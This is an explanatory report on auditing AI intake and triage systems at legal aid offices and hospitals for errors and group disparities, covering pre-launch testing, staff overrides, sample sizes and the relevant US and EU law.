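Eligibility for legal aid often depends on a number. A single person who earns $15,000 a year is under the 2026 income limit of $19,950. If the software records "fifteen" as "fifty", a fixed rule will reject him, and staff might never review the call. Errors in dates cause similar trouble. If a tenant calls on the 10th about a hearing on the 13th and the software records "30th", she loses the same-day attention the office gives to callers with hearings within a week.

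Small differences in error rates add up over a call. If the outcome depends on five words and each has the same chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − word error rate)⁵.

With the most accurate system in Beck and colleagues' test, that is 23% for a General American speaker, 31% for a speaker of African American Vernacular and 39% for a Mexican speaker. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that important words are no harder to recognise than others, though they may well be. *Voice Agents* (2026), a review of the field, reports that when patients mix two languages, software can get many of the important words wrong even if its overall error rate looks acceptable.

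Grammar matters as well as vocabulary. In African American English, "my chest be hurting" means the pain keeps coming back, while "my chest hurting" means it hurts now. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) cites research showing that speech recognition often fails on this use of "be". A system that drops the word omits that the pain recurs, which a nurse would want to know.

Reading the key facts back and asking the caller to confirm them can catch errors, but the system may also misinterpret the confirmation. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes a telephone assistant for patients that transcribed the Spanish "sí" as the letter C or the word "see" and so recorded wrong answers. Asking callers to press 1 for yes and 2 for no avoids the problem.

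### Tests to run before launch

An office should test its system on its own past messages, because published results come mostly from exam questions, Reddit posts and actors. It could take about 200 messages that were hard to sort, remove identifying details and have experienced staff agree on the right outcome for each. People who speak a given dialect or write English as a second language should then retell the messages in their own words. Other versions could be very short, dramatic or full of typing errors. Staff should check that each version keeps the facts that determine the right outcome.

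The office then compares the system's answers with the correct ones and counts the changes in each direction, as in an audit of names. Suppose rewriting 200 messages in the style of a second-language speaker changes 20 answers, and the system rates the case as less urgent in 15 of them. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

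People should read the answers when the system gives free-text advice instead of a category. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used three models to judge the same medical answers and found that the models barely agreed. On one set of answers, two of the models gave opposite, statistically significant results on whether vaguely worded questions led to more advice to see a doctor. An office that can't read every answer should use several models as judges and check a sample by hand.

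If the system writes summaries, staff should list the facts in each message, then count how many the summary omits and how many it adds that were not in the message. They should keep separate counts for each style. Bilingual staff can do the same for translations, checking negatives, dates and drug names especially carefully.

For telephone intake, the office could ask at least ten people from each main language or dialect group to act out calls on ordinary phones, with background noise and pauses. *Beyond WER* (2026) points out that few studies of accented speech check whether software captures names and other key terms. The office should therefore score how accurately the system records the facts that decide a case, such as symptoms, income, hearing dates and yes-or-no answers. It can then set a minimum for every group, such as 98% of these facts recorded correctly after confirmation. If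 the system falls short in any language, the office can send those callers straight to a person.

Finally, the office should give some of the same retold messages to the staff who now sort incoming messages, without showing anyone two versions of one case. A system that changes its answer in 5% of retellings would improve on staff who change theirs in 15%, but would be a poor replacement for staff who change theirs in 2%.

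## Staff review and monitoring after launch

Even after an intake system passes its tests, its output has no effect until a nurse or intake worker acts on it. When that person has the final say, she may catch the system's errors, accept them, or overrule the system more often for some groups than for others.

Staff can restore the old gap by overruling the software more often for one group than another, even if the software treats everyone alike. Suppose a triage system flags 85 of every 100 seriously ill patients in each of two groups, and nurses act on 95% of the flags in one group and 85% in the other. About 81 patients in the first group and 72 in the second then get urgent care, a difference that an audit of the software alone would miss.

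### When staff adopt the errors

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) showed 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency. The researchers randomly varied whether he was White or Black and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim. For each call, participants chose whether to send medical help or, if they thought he might turn violent, the police.

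One group got no advice. The others got suggestions from a language model that was either even-handed or trained to suggest the police more often for Black and Muslim men. Each suggestion was either an instruction to call for police help or only a flag marking the call for risk of violence. The table gives odds ratios for the clinicians. The last column shows how much a suggestion of police raised the odds that they called the police.

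| Advice | Black, compared with White | Muslim, compared with religion not mentioned | Effect of the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Even-handed instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
| Even-handed flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |

Only the biased instruction produced a significant disparity. If clinicians called the police for 40% of White men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for 51% of Black men. People without clinical training responded similarly, so clinical expertise did little to reduce the effect of the biased instruction.

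The difference between 1.54 and 1.12 could easily be due to chance. The last column gives better evidence that wording matters, since the biased instruction had a large effect on clinicians and the biased flag had none. But the even-handed flag seemed to have less effect than the even-handed instruction, so softer wording may weaken good advice too. The summaries stated race outright, which may have put participants on their guard when a name or an accent would not have.

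Other experiments show people following bad advice. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a study in which 528 Americans chose between equally qualified job applicants. Without AI, they picked White and non-White men equally often, but when the AI was severely biased, they chose the candidates it recommended about 90% of the time. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, and a triage nurse would come to trust a good system in roughly the same way.

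### When the advice is sound

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, tested how good advice from GPT-4 affected physicians' decisions. Fifty American physicians watched an actor describe tiredness and breathlessness after a walk, in a case that called for aspirin and a trip to the emergency department. Half saw a White man and half saw a Black woman read the same script. The physicians answered four questions, saw or asked for GPT-4's advice, and could then change their answers.

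Only 12% of the physicians got the triage question right at first, and 26% would have sent the patient home for a week. With GPT-4's help, average scores across the four questions rose from 47% to 65% for the White man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. The physicians accepted the advice about equally for both patients, so the gap between the two patients barely changed, from 16 points to 15.

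The study's conclusions about bias are stronger than its evidence supports. Its videos showed only one White man and one Black woman, so the effects of race, sex and acting can't be separated. Only 25 physicians watched each video, too few to rule out a moderate difference in how they responded to the AI's advice. The study also had no comparison group that reviewed the case a second time without AI.

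*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. Software could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. That is some reassurance that busy doctors don't just copy what they are given, though the notes would look the same if doctors had ignored the chatbot's output.

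### Overrides that differ by group

The best evidence on overrides comes from courts, where judges see a risk score and then decide for themselves. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges departed systematically from sentencing recommendations. The review *Man and machine* (2026) reports that these departures favoured some defendants based on age, marital status and employment, but were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. Discretion also benefited young people, who would have received longer sentences if judges had strictly followed the recommendations.

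The quality of overrides also varies by judge. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked. A hospital that measured only the average quality of overrides would miss any staff whose overrides improve on the algorithm's recommendations.

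Unequal treatment may also come from which alerts the software shows. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates by Patient Race* (Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.8 million ordinary pop-up alerts shown to 512 primary care providers in one New York health system. Providers acted on about 15% of them. They responded slightly less often for Black patients than for White patients, but no racial difference remained significant after adjustment for the specific alert and provider. The mix of alerts did differ between groups, with vaccination alerts making up a smaller share for Hispanic patients, for example. Some of this difference may reflect patients' actual needs, but a hospital that finds unequal responses should check which alerts the software sends before blaming staff.

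### What a reviewer can add

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) concludes that human review is unlikely to protect people from bad algorithms, because reviewers are poor at judging the quality of an algorithm's output. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

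Child protection hotlines have had better results. At one hotline, a software fault caused a tool to show staff some wrong risk scores. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a Colorado county where teams of social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For about half of 4,681 children, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care. The tool made no recommendations, and the teams were free to ignore the score. Children in that group later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (p = 0.07) and did significantly better on a broader index of harm, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

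Without the score, the rate at which teams investigated low-risk Black children was about 60 percentage points higher than the rate for other low-risk children. With the score, the rates were similar. The result for Black children is based on 170 children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared, so the size of the change is very uncertain. The researchers also estimated that if the county had simply investigated the highest-scoring cases, it would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did, with no sign of a larger fall in harm for them.

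The most likely reason for the good results is that the teams had information that the software lacked. The score was based on past records, but the teams had also heard what the caller reported that day. An intake worker who reads only an AI summary doesn't have that extra information and can't catch a misheard word, such as the "can't" in the call about a numb arm, which is another reason to let her see or hear the applicant's own words.

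### Wording a flag or a summary

Instructions change decisions in real use as well as in experiments. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied Kentucky judges who already received a risk level for each defendant. In June 2011, the state added a recommendation not to require money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright suggests that this was because the recommendation let judges share the blame if a released defendant reoffended. In an earlier draft, Albright (2024) also found that Black defendants gained less than White defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often.

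The same cover would protect a nurse who leaves a patient in the waiting room because the screen reads "routine". An intake system should therefore give instructions only when they speed help up, and only for rules that the office has checked and can afford to apply too often. "Hearing in three days: call today" is a good instruction. For everything else, a description leaves more room for judgement:

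- Weak: "Low urgency. Book a routine appointment."
- Better: "Pressure in the chest for 40 minutes, with nausea. Patient has not said whether it spreads to the arm or jaw."

If the system lists what it failed to find out, the nurse knows what to ask next. A description can still be slanted, for instance if it changes "I'm in pain" to "claims to be in pain". Staff may also take a missing flag to mean that all is well, so the screen should list the dangers the system checked for. Adam and colleagues tested one pair of wordings for one unusual decision, so an office should test its own wordings on its staff with invented cases.

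### Recording each step

The log that an office keeps from the first contact should run through to the result.

| Step | What to record | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Started | Time, language, phone or web, software version | A group that rarely applies |
| Finished | Last question answered, any request for a person | A question at which one group gives up |
| Escalated | The system's rating, the staff rating, the reason for any change | Uneven flags or uneven overrides |
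| Served | Waiting time, who responded, help given or reason for refusal | Slower or lesser service |
| Outcome | Emergency surgery, intensive care, missed hearing, lost home | Cases rated too low |

Gaps that look small at individual steps compound into a larger one. Suppose 80% of English speakers finish the questions, staff escalate 50% of those who finish, and 60% of those escalated get a lawyer. For Spanish speakers the figures are 70%, 45% and 60%. Then 24% of English speakers and 19% of Spanish speakers end up with a lawyer, so a Spanish speaker is about a fifth less likely to get one.

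Overrides are easiest to judge if staff write down their own rating before they see the system's. This takes time, but doing it for a random tenth of cases would be enough. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 499 assessments in which clinicians first disagreed with the AI. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these and were right in 96% of them. They kept their own answer in the other 104 and were right in 32%. An intake office could make the same count for each group and each reviewer. If overrides that lower a rating are usually right for White patients but usually wrong for Black patients, the office has found a disparity that arises in staff overrides.

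### Comparing people with similar need

Hospitals can work out a patient's need after the visit. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care*, did this for 5.3 million visits by comparing each patient's triage level with the care and resources the patient went on to use. Very ill patients whom nurses had undertriaged waited 8 minutes longer than those they had triaged correctly. A hospital can use the same method to measure the share of very ill patients in each group whom the new system undertriages. As in tests before launch, the hospital should rely where possible on events that leave doctors little choice.

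A law office can have two lawyers read a sample of files with names removed and decide how urgent each case was. The sample must include people whom the system rated as low priority or turned away, because those whose urgency it underestimated are among them. The office should also call some of the people who gave up. It can then compare groups among people with the same type of problem and a similar deadline.

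Like the audit, these checks need repeating whenever the software changes. Jeremiah Hinson, who helped develop the Johns Hopkins triage tool, told Brooks that his team compares the tool's accuracy between groups each time they deploy it.

### How many cases it takes

In the experiment with filmed actors, nurses undertriaged 22% of Black actors' cases and 18% of White actors'. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size at the usual threshold (p < 0.05), an office needs this many cases in each group:

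n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The two rates are p₁ and p₂, and 7.85 comes from the chosen threshold and the 80%. For rates of 0.22 and 0.18, the expression in brackets is 0.319 and the squared difference is 0.0016, so n is about 1,570. n depends mostly on the difference between the two rates.

| True undertriage rates | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 18% | 6,040 |
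| 22% and 18% | 1,570 |
| 26% and 18% | 420 |
| 30% and 18% | 195 |

A small legal aid office may not see 1,570 people from each group in a year. With 300 in each, it would miss a real gap of four points about three-quarters of the time. When the groups are unequal in size, the office needs more clients in total. If one client in ten speaks Spanish, it needs about 920 Spanish speakers and 8,300 others. An office with 2,000 clients a year would take more than four and a half years to see that many. Someone must also decide the right urgency of every case, which would take over 500 hours for two groups of 1,570 at ten minutes a file.

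An office in this position should not report that it looked for a gap and found none. It has three better options.

Offices that use the same software can pool their results. Six offices with 300 cases per group each would have enough cases between them. Each office should compare groups among its own clients before anyone combines the differences, as with hospitals that differ in accuracy. Pooling can still hide a problem at one office if the other five have none.

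Test cases are quicker. After every update, the office can rerun the invented cases from its pre-launch audit. It can also test its reviewers by slipping wrong ratings into training exercises. If staff catch only four of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate is almost certainly below half, and the office can conclude that review isn't working without a larger study.

The third option is to read individual failures. When an urgent case waits too long, someone traces it through the record to find the step that went wrong. A single misheard income is enough to justify reading incomes back to callers. But failures alone cannot establish a disparity, because reviewers also need to know how often the same failures happen to other groups. Finding no failures doesn't prove much either. If staff check 60 Spanish calls and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high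 as 5%.

### When to stop, and how to reach a person

Before launch, an office should write down what would make it switch the system off. Some failures, such as telling someone with signs of a stroke to wait or closing the file of a tenant with a hearing that week, should stop the system at once, at least for the affected language or type of case. The office should also pause the system if any group is clearly doing worse than under the old intake process, even if the gap between groups has narrowed.

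An office that tests each month's figures separately for a gap between groups at p < 0.05 has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). It can respond to a first alarm by reading the cases behind it, and stop using the system if those cases show a real fault or the gap persists. Waiting for statistical proof before acting on an obvious fault would be a worse mistake than responding to a false alarm. The office can stop only if the old intake route still works, so it cannot dismiss its telephone staff in the first month.

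Users should also be able to reach a person at any point. Every screen should offer this option, and every call should accept a spoken request or a single key press, without making anyone finish the questions first. The system should pass on the answers already given so that nobody has to repeat a painful story. When the office is closed, the system should give the user a callback time and, if there may be danger, an emergency number. Staff can test this by calling in each language and asking for help. For each language, they should record how many people ask for a person, how many reach one and how long it takes, because a much longer wait for Spanish speakers than for English speakers is itself a disparity.

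### People who will not give their race

All these comparisons require the office to know which group each person belongs to, and some people have good reasons not to say. A tenant may fear that her answer will reach the immigration authorities or count against her. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the county did not know the ethnicity of 34% of the children.

Missing ethnicity data can hide the gap the office is looking for. Suppose 300 Hispanic clients apply, and staff undertriage 18% of the 200 who state their ethnicity and 30% of the 100 who do not. The true rate is 22%, but the office sees 18%, the same as the rate for White clients. People who distrust the office because it has treated them badly may well be the ones who decline to state their ethnicity.

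The office can make the question about race easier to answer by explaining its purpose, making it optional, and hiding the answer from the staff and software that sort the case. It should also treat people who decline to answer as a group, because it still knows how long they waited and what help they got. If they fare worse than everyone else, something is wrong, whatever their race. Guessing race from names and addresses would fill the blanks, but it misclassifies many people and overrides the choice of those who declined.

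Asking demographic questions at the end of intake puts off fewer applicants but misses those who quit partway through. The office needs to know each applicant's language from the start anyway, to serve them. For race and ethnicity, it could spend a few weeks asking a random half of applicants at the start and the other half at the end. If asking early drives few people away, the office can keep those questions at the start and learn who is dropping out.

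## What the law requires

An office whose monitoring shows that it serves Spanish speakers worse than English speakers may not have broken any law. That depends largely on whether the law forbids only deliberate discrimination or also neutral practices with unequal effects. The US federal government has spent 2025 and 2026 dropping rules against such practices.

### Intent and effect

Lawyers call deliberate unequal treatment "disparate treatment", as when a receptionist hangs up on callers because they are Black. A practice has a "disparate impact" when it applies the same rule to everyone but harms one group more, without a good enough reason.

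Most AI bias is disparate impact because nobody intended it, and this includes the bias in the risk score that used cost as a proxy for illness. Under a disparate-impact rule, a court typically asks whether the practice causes a substantial disparity, whether the organisation needs it for a legitimate purpose, and whether an alternative would serve that purpose with less disparity. The risk score would probably have failed the last test, because a version that also predicted health was much less biased.

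Under a rule against intentional discrimination, a patient would have to show that the hospital chose the score at least partly because it would disadvantage Black patients. Showing that the hospital knew about the effect and accepted it is usually not enough.

Deliberately using race to decide who gets what counts as disparate treatment, even if the purpose is to help. The clinic schedule that used race to equalise waiting times therefore carries more legal risk than the biased schedule it replaced. A hospital can avoid this risk by measuring outcomes by race and fixing the cause of any disparity for everyone, for example by predicting illness instead of cost.

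Neither kind of rule offers much protection against class bias. US federal civil rights law does not generally prohibit discrimination against people for being poor or homeless, although some of the largest biases found in audits of medical models involved income and homelessness. People with a psychiatric history may be protected, because it can count as a disability.

### The federal retreat since 2025

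Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including nearly every hospital and many legal aid offices. For decades, federal agencies' regulations under Title VI also banned neutral practices with discriminatory effects.

In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals could not sue to enforce the Title VI regulations that ban practices with discriminatory effects. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) quotes the Court's statement that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. After *Sandoval*, people harmed by a neutral practice had to rely on federal agencies to enforce the regulations.

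The agencies have now given up much of that role. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the government to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible (Executive Order 14281). That December, the Department of Justice removed the ban on criteria and methods with discriminatory effects from its Title VI regulations (Department of Justice, 2025; Federal Register, 2025). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did the same in July 2026, with immediate effect.

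LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) reports that HHS removed both the ban on discriminatory effects and a provision that let funded organisations give special consideration to race in order to reach groups they were not serving adequately. LeadingAge concludes that people with disparate-impact claims about race effectively have no recourse under Title VI.

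HHS argues that the old provisions pushed hospitals towards racial balancing. It will still investigate intentional discrimination, and will consider statistical disparities alongside other evidence of intent. A hospital that finds a gap and ignores it could therefore create evidence against itself. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against looking for gaps, but a hospital that finds a gap and fixes it is in a much better position than one that ignores it.

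The retreat does not repeal state discrimination laws, some of which cover discriminatory effects. HHS's disability and age regulations also still refer to effects, so a triage tool that wrongly downgrades older patients may be easier to challenge than one that does the same to Black patients.

### Section 1557 and decision support tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes. A 2024 rule under it deals directly with software. eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the online text of the federal regulations, contains three duties in section 92.210:

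1. A hospital or clinic must not discriminate through its use of patient care decision support tools.
2. It must make reasonable, continuing efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
3. For each such tool, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The rule binds the hospital that uses a tool, and it binds the vendor only if the vendor also receives HHS funding. It covers any method that supports clinical decisions, automated or not, including both chatbots and the paper ESI handbook. According to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, it doesn't cover tools unrelated to clinical decisions, such as those for scheduling patients. So the model that made Black patients wait longer would probably fall outside section 92.210, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

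Whether the second duty applies depends on a tool's inputs. The Johns Hopkins triage score does not use race, but it does use age and sex, so the duty covers it. The third duty then applies to the risk of discrimination in general, so the hospital should consider race too. It is less clear whether the second duty covers a chatbot that receives only a patient's free text. The chatbot has no field for race or age, but its responses may change if the patient writes in a dialect or says "I'm 78". A hospital would be safer treating it as covered.

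The rule does not define reasonable efforts. In the explanation published with it, HHS listed factors it might consider, including:

- the hospital's size and resources
- whether it used the tool as the developer intended
- what the developer had disclosed about possible discrimination
- whether the hospital had a process for evaluating its tools.

A large hospital might meet that standard by questioning its vendor, recording the answers and training its nurses, even if it never ran a counterfactual audit. It would struggle to do so if it never asked the vendor anything.

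Section 92.210 remains in force. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only insofar as they expanded sex discrimination to include gender identity. The HHS notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list section 92.210 among the affected provisions.

Enforcement is much less certain. The duties to identify tools and reduce risk took effect on May 1, 2025. Shortly before, the American College of Radiology wrote that HHS's enforcement plans had become less clear because the department had removed compliance resources and was reorganising. There seems to be no publicly reported case of HHS penalising a hospital under section 92.210.

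The July 2026 change to HHS's Title VI regulations also makes it less clear what section 1557 prohibits. The section 1557 rule requires hospitals to follow the specific prohibitions in those regulations, which no longer cover unintended racial effects. LeadingAge describes the change as limited to Title VI, but a hospital accused of using a racially biased tool would surely argue that section 1557 now requires proof of intent too.

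### Translation in a medical chatbot

The same rule requires a qualified human translator to review a hospital's machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the text is complex, technical or non-literal.

A hospital would struggle to meet this requirement with a chatbot that questions a patient in Spanish and gives the nurse an English summary, because nobody can review the translation of a live conversation before the nurse needs it. The hospital could have a translator approve a fixed set of Spanish questions in advance, and have a qualified interpreter or bilingual nurse speak to the patient before anyone relies on the summary. The rule also requires hospitals to provide free language help and to tell people about it on intake forms.

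### When triage software is a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on January 29, sets out four conditions that software must meet to be excluded from that category. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG trace. It must work from ordinary medical information, support a health professional's decision, and let that professional independently check the basis for its recommendations.

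A chatbot that advises patients does not meet the third condition, because its user is not a professional. The FDA treats software as a device if it gives patients or their carers recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, though under other policies it does not enforce the requirements against some lower-risk software.

Emergency triage software for nurses probably fails the fourth condition. The FDA thinks a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision lacks the time to check the software's reasoning, and warns that urgency makes people rely too much on automated advice. One of its examples is software that recommends a care pathway for back pain. The FDA does not intend to regulate this software as a device for long-standing pain if the other conditions are met, but it does for pain after an injury. The National Law Review notes that the 2026 version dropped most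 of the language under which time-critical software automatically failed the third condition, but an emergency tool must still meet the fourth.

The guidance recommends that makers of unregulated software describe their data well enough for clinicians to judge whether it represents their patients, including by sex and ethnicity. It also suggests telling clinicians about groups for which performance is untested or highly variable. The recommendations are not binding, and a maker could follow them by disclosing that it never tested the software on Spanish speakers.

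### What a legal intake tool may say

Every US state restricts the practice of law to licensed lawyers, with some exceptions. Definitions vary, but they usually distinguish legal information, which anyone may give, from legal advice, which applies the law to a particular person's situation.

| Usually information | Usually advice |
|---|---|
| "A court summons shows when you must respond." | "You should ask the judge to dismiss your case because the notice was late." |
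| "Some tenants can raise poor repairs as a defence." | "The broken heating gives you a good defence." |
| "This office takes eviction cases for people under its income limit." | "You don't have a case." |

An intake tool can avoid most of the trouble by describing the office's rules instead of the person's legal rights. Missouri Tenant Help does roughly this by hedging its answers about eligibility. Classifying a problem as an eviction requires some legal judgement, but sending the person to an eviction lawyer is different from telling her how to defend the case.

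"You don't have a case" is the riskiest statement in the table. In *Togstad v. Vesely* (1980), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a malpractice award against a lawyer who had told a woman, at their only meeting, that he did not think she had a case. She did not consult another lawyer until the deadline to sue had passed. A tool that rejects an applicant should therefore say that the office cannot help, warn that deadlines may apply, and suggest other places to seek help.

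A lawyer who supervises the tool has more freedom, because lawyers may give advice and use assistants. But professional rules require lawyers to supervise non-lawyer assistants, and the American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI applies the same principle to software. Lawyers must also generally keep what prospective clients tell them confidential, even if they never take the case.

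These limits protect people from bad advice, but they also keep useful answers from people who will never get a lawyer. A tenant who can afford a lawyer can ask whether her broken heating is a defence, while a tenant the office turns away gets a leaflet about defences in general. Jotwell cites a lawsuit by Upsolve, a non-profit that wanted trained non-lawyers to give free advice to people sued over debts in New York. A federal judge sided with Upsolve in 2022, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2025 and sent the case back. Some states, including Arizona and Utah, license non-lawyers to give limited advice, but those licences don't cover chatbots.

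### Choosing clients

Professional rules do little about the selective replies that researchers found among private lawyers. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 8.4(g) prohibits discrimination in the practice of law, but explicitly does not limit a lawyer's ability to accept or decline a client. It also binds lawyers only in states that have adopted it.

A federal law from 1866 limits that freedom by giving people of every race the same right to make contracts, so someone whom a private lawyer refuses because of race may be able to sue. She would have to prove that the lawyer would otherwise have taken her as a client, which is very hard when the only evidence is an unanswered email. An intake system could make such a claim easier to prove, because it leaves a record of each applicant, each answer and the instructions the firm gave it.

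### What remains of Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 AI Act came closest to requiring US organisations to look for bias at intake. It covered health care and legal services, and would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Users would also have had to carry out yearly impact assessments.

The act never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026), and the governor signed a replacement on May 14. The replacement drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the required risk programmes, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). It mainly requires notices and record-keeping instead.

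Colorado's new AI law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), still covers health care but no longer lists legal services. It requires organisations to tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision. If the decision goes against them, the organisation must explain the system's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review. The reviewer must look at the primary evidence and not default to the system's output.

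Most hospitals are exempt from these duties. The exemption covers providers subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, that operate from a location in Colorado. These providers only have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technology, plus specific disclosures if a system decides who gets financial assistance. The full duties could still apply to a cash-only clinic that HIPAA does not cover.

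The exemption does not cover the law's section on liability. That section confirms that both developers and users can be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and divides fault between them. It also voids most contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination, so a hospital generally cannot rely on a vendor's promise to cover losses from the hospital's own discrimination.

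A separate law, also taking effect in January, requires chatbot operators to tell users that they are talking to AI. The law also bans presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The attorney general published draft rules for both laws in August 2026 and scheduled a hearing for October 26.

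### Europe

The EU's 2000 Race Equality Directive bans indirect discrimination in health care and in services available to the public, unless the organisation can show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. A racially biased triage score could therefore be unlawful in France even if nobody intended the bias.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that triage emergency patients, systems that rank emergency calls, and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, including health care. AI in a medical device can also be high-risk if the device needs an outside safety assessment.

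Legal intake mostly falls outside the list. The entry on justice covers AI that helps courts interpret facts and apply the law, so it does not cover a law firm's client intake form. The entry on public services might cover AI that a state-run legal aid board uses to decide eligibility, but the text does not mention legal aid.

Makers of high-risk systems must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them. Hospitals must assign trained people to oversee these systems. Before first using a system on the list, public hospitals, and private ones that provide public services, must also assess how it would affect people's fundamental rights.

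None of these high-risk duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed systems, including those for emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Many systems on the market by then will remain exempt until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must eventually comply.

### Two chatbots

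Suppose a hospital and a legal aid office in Denver each launch a chatbot. The hospital's chatbot asks patients about their symptoms, tells them whether to come to the emergency department, and suggests an ESI level to the nurse. The legal aid office's chatbot asks tenants about their problems and rejects cases outside the office's criteria. The last row of the table covers the same tools if they were used in the EU.

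| Rule | Hospital chatbot | Legal aid chatbot | Bias test required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VI | Applies, but only to intentional discrimination | Same, if federally funded | No |
| Section 1557 | Applies | Does not normally apply | No, but the hospital must make reasonable efforts to reduce risk |
| FDA guidance | Probably a medical device | Does not apply | No |
| Limits on legal advice | Do not apply | Restrict what it tells tenants | No |
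| Colorado's 2027 decision law | General notice to patients | Legal services not covered | No |
| EU AI Act | High-risk from December 2027 | Probably not high-risk | Makers must check data for bias |

The hospital has more to do. It must record the chatbot as a decision support tool, reduce the risk of discrimination, arrange human review of translations, and check how the vendor has dealt with the FDA. If the FDA reviews the product, it might ask about performance in different groups, but the January guidance does not require testing by race or dialect. A hospital could plausibly comply with everything in the table without learning whether the chatbot undertriages Black women with chest pain.

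The legal aid office faces even fewer requirements. If its chatbot accepts Emily Walsh and rejects Lakisha Washington when both have the same eviction notice, that may be evidence of discrimination, but no rule in the table requires the office to test for this beforehand. The chatbot could also turn away more Spanish speakers than English speakers for years without anyone being required to count how many people it rejected from each group.

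Either office can put the missing requirement into its purchase contract. The vendor would have to supply error rates for each group, let the office run its own audit, and give notice before changing the model. The office could also keep the right to end the contract without penalty if the system performs below an agreed minimum for any group.
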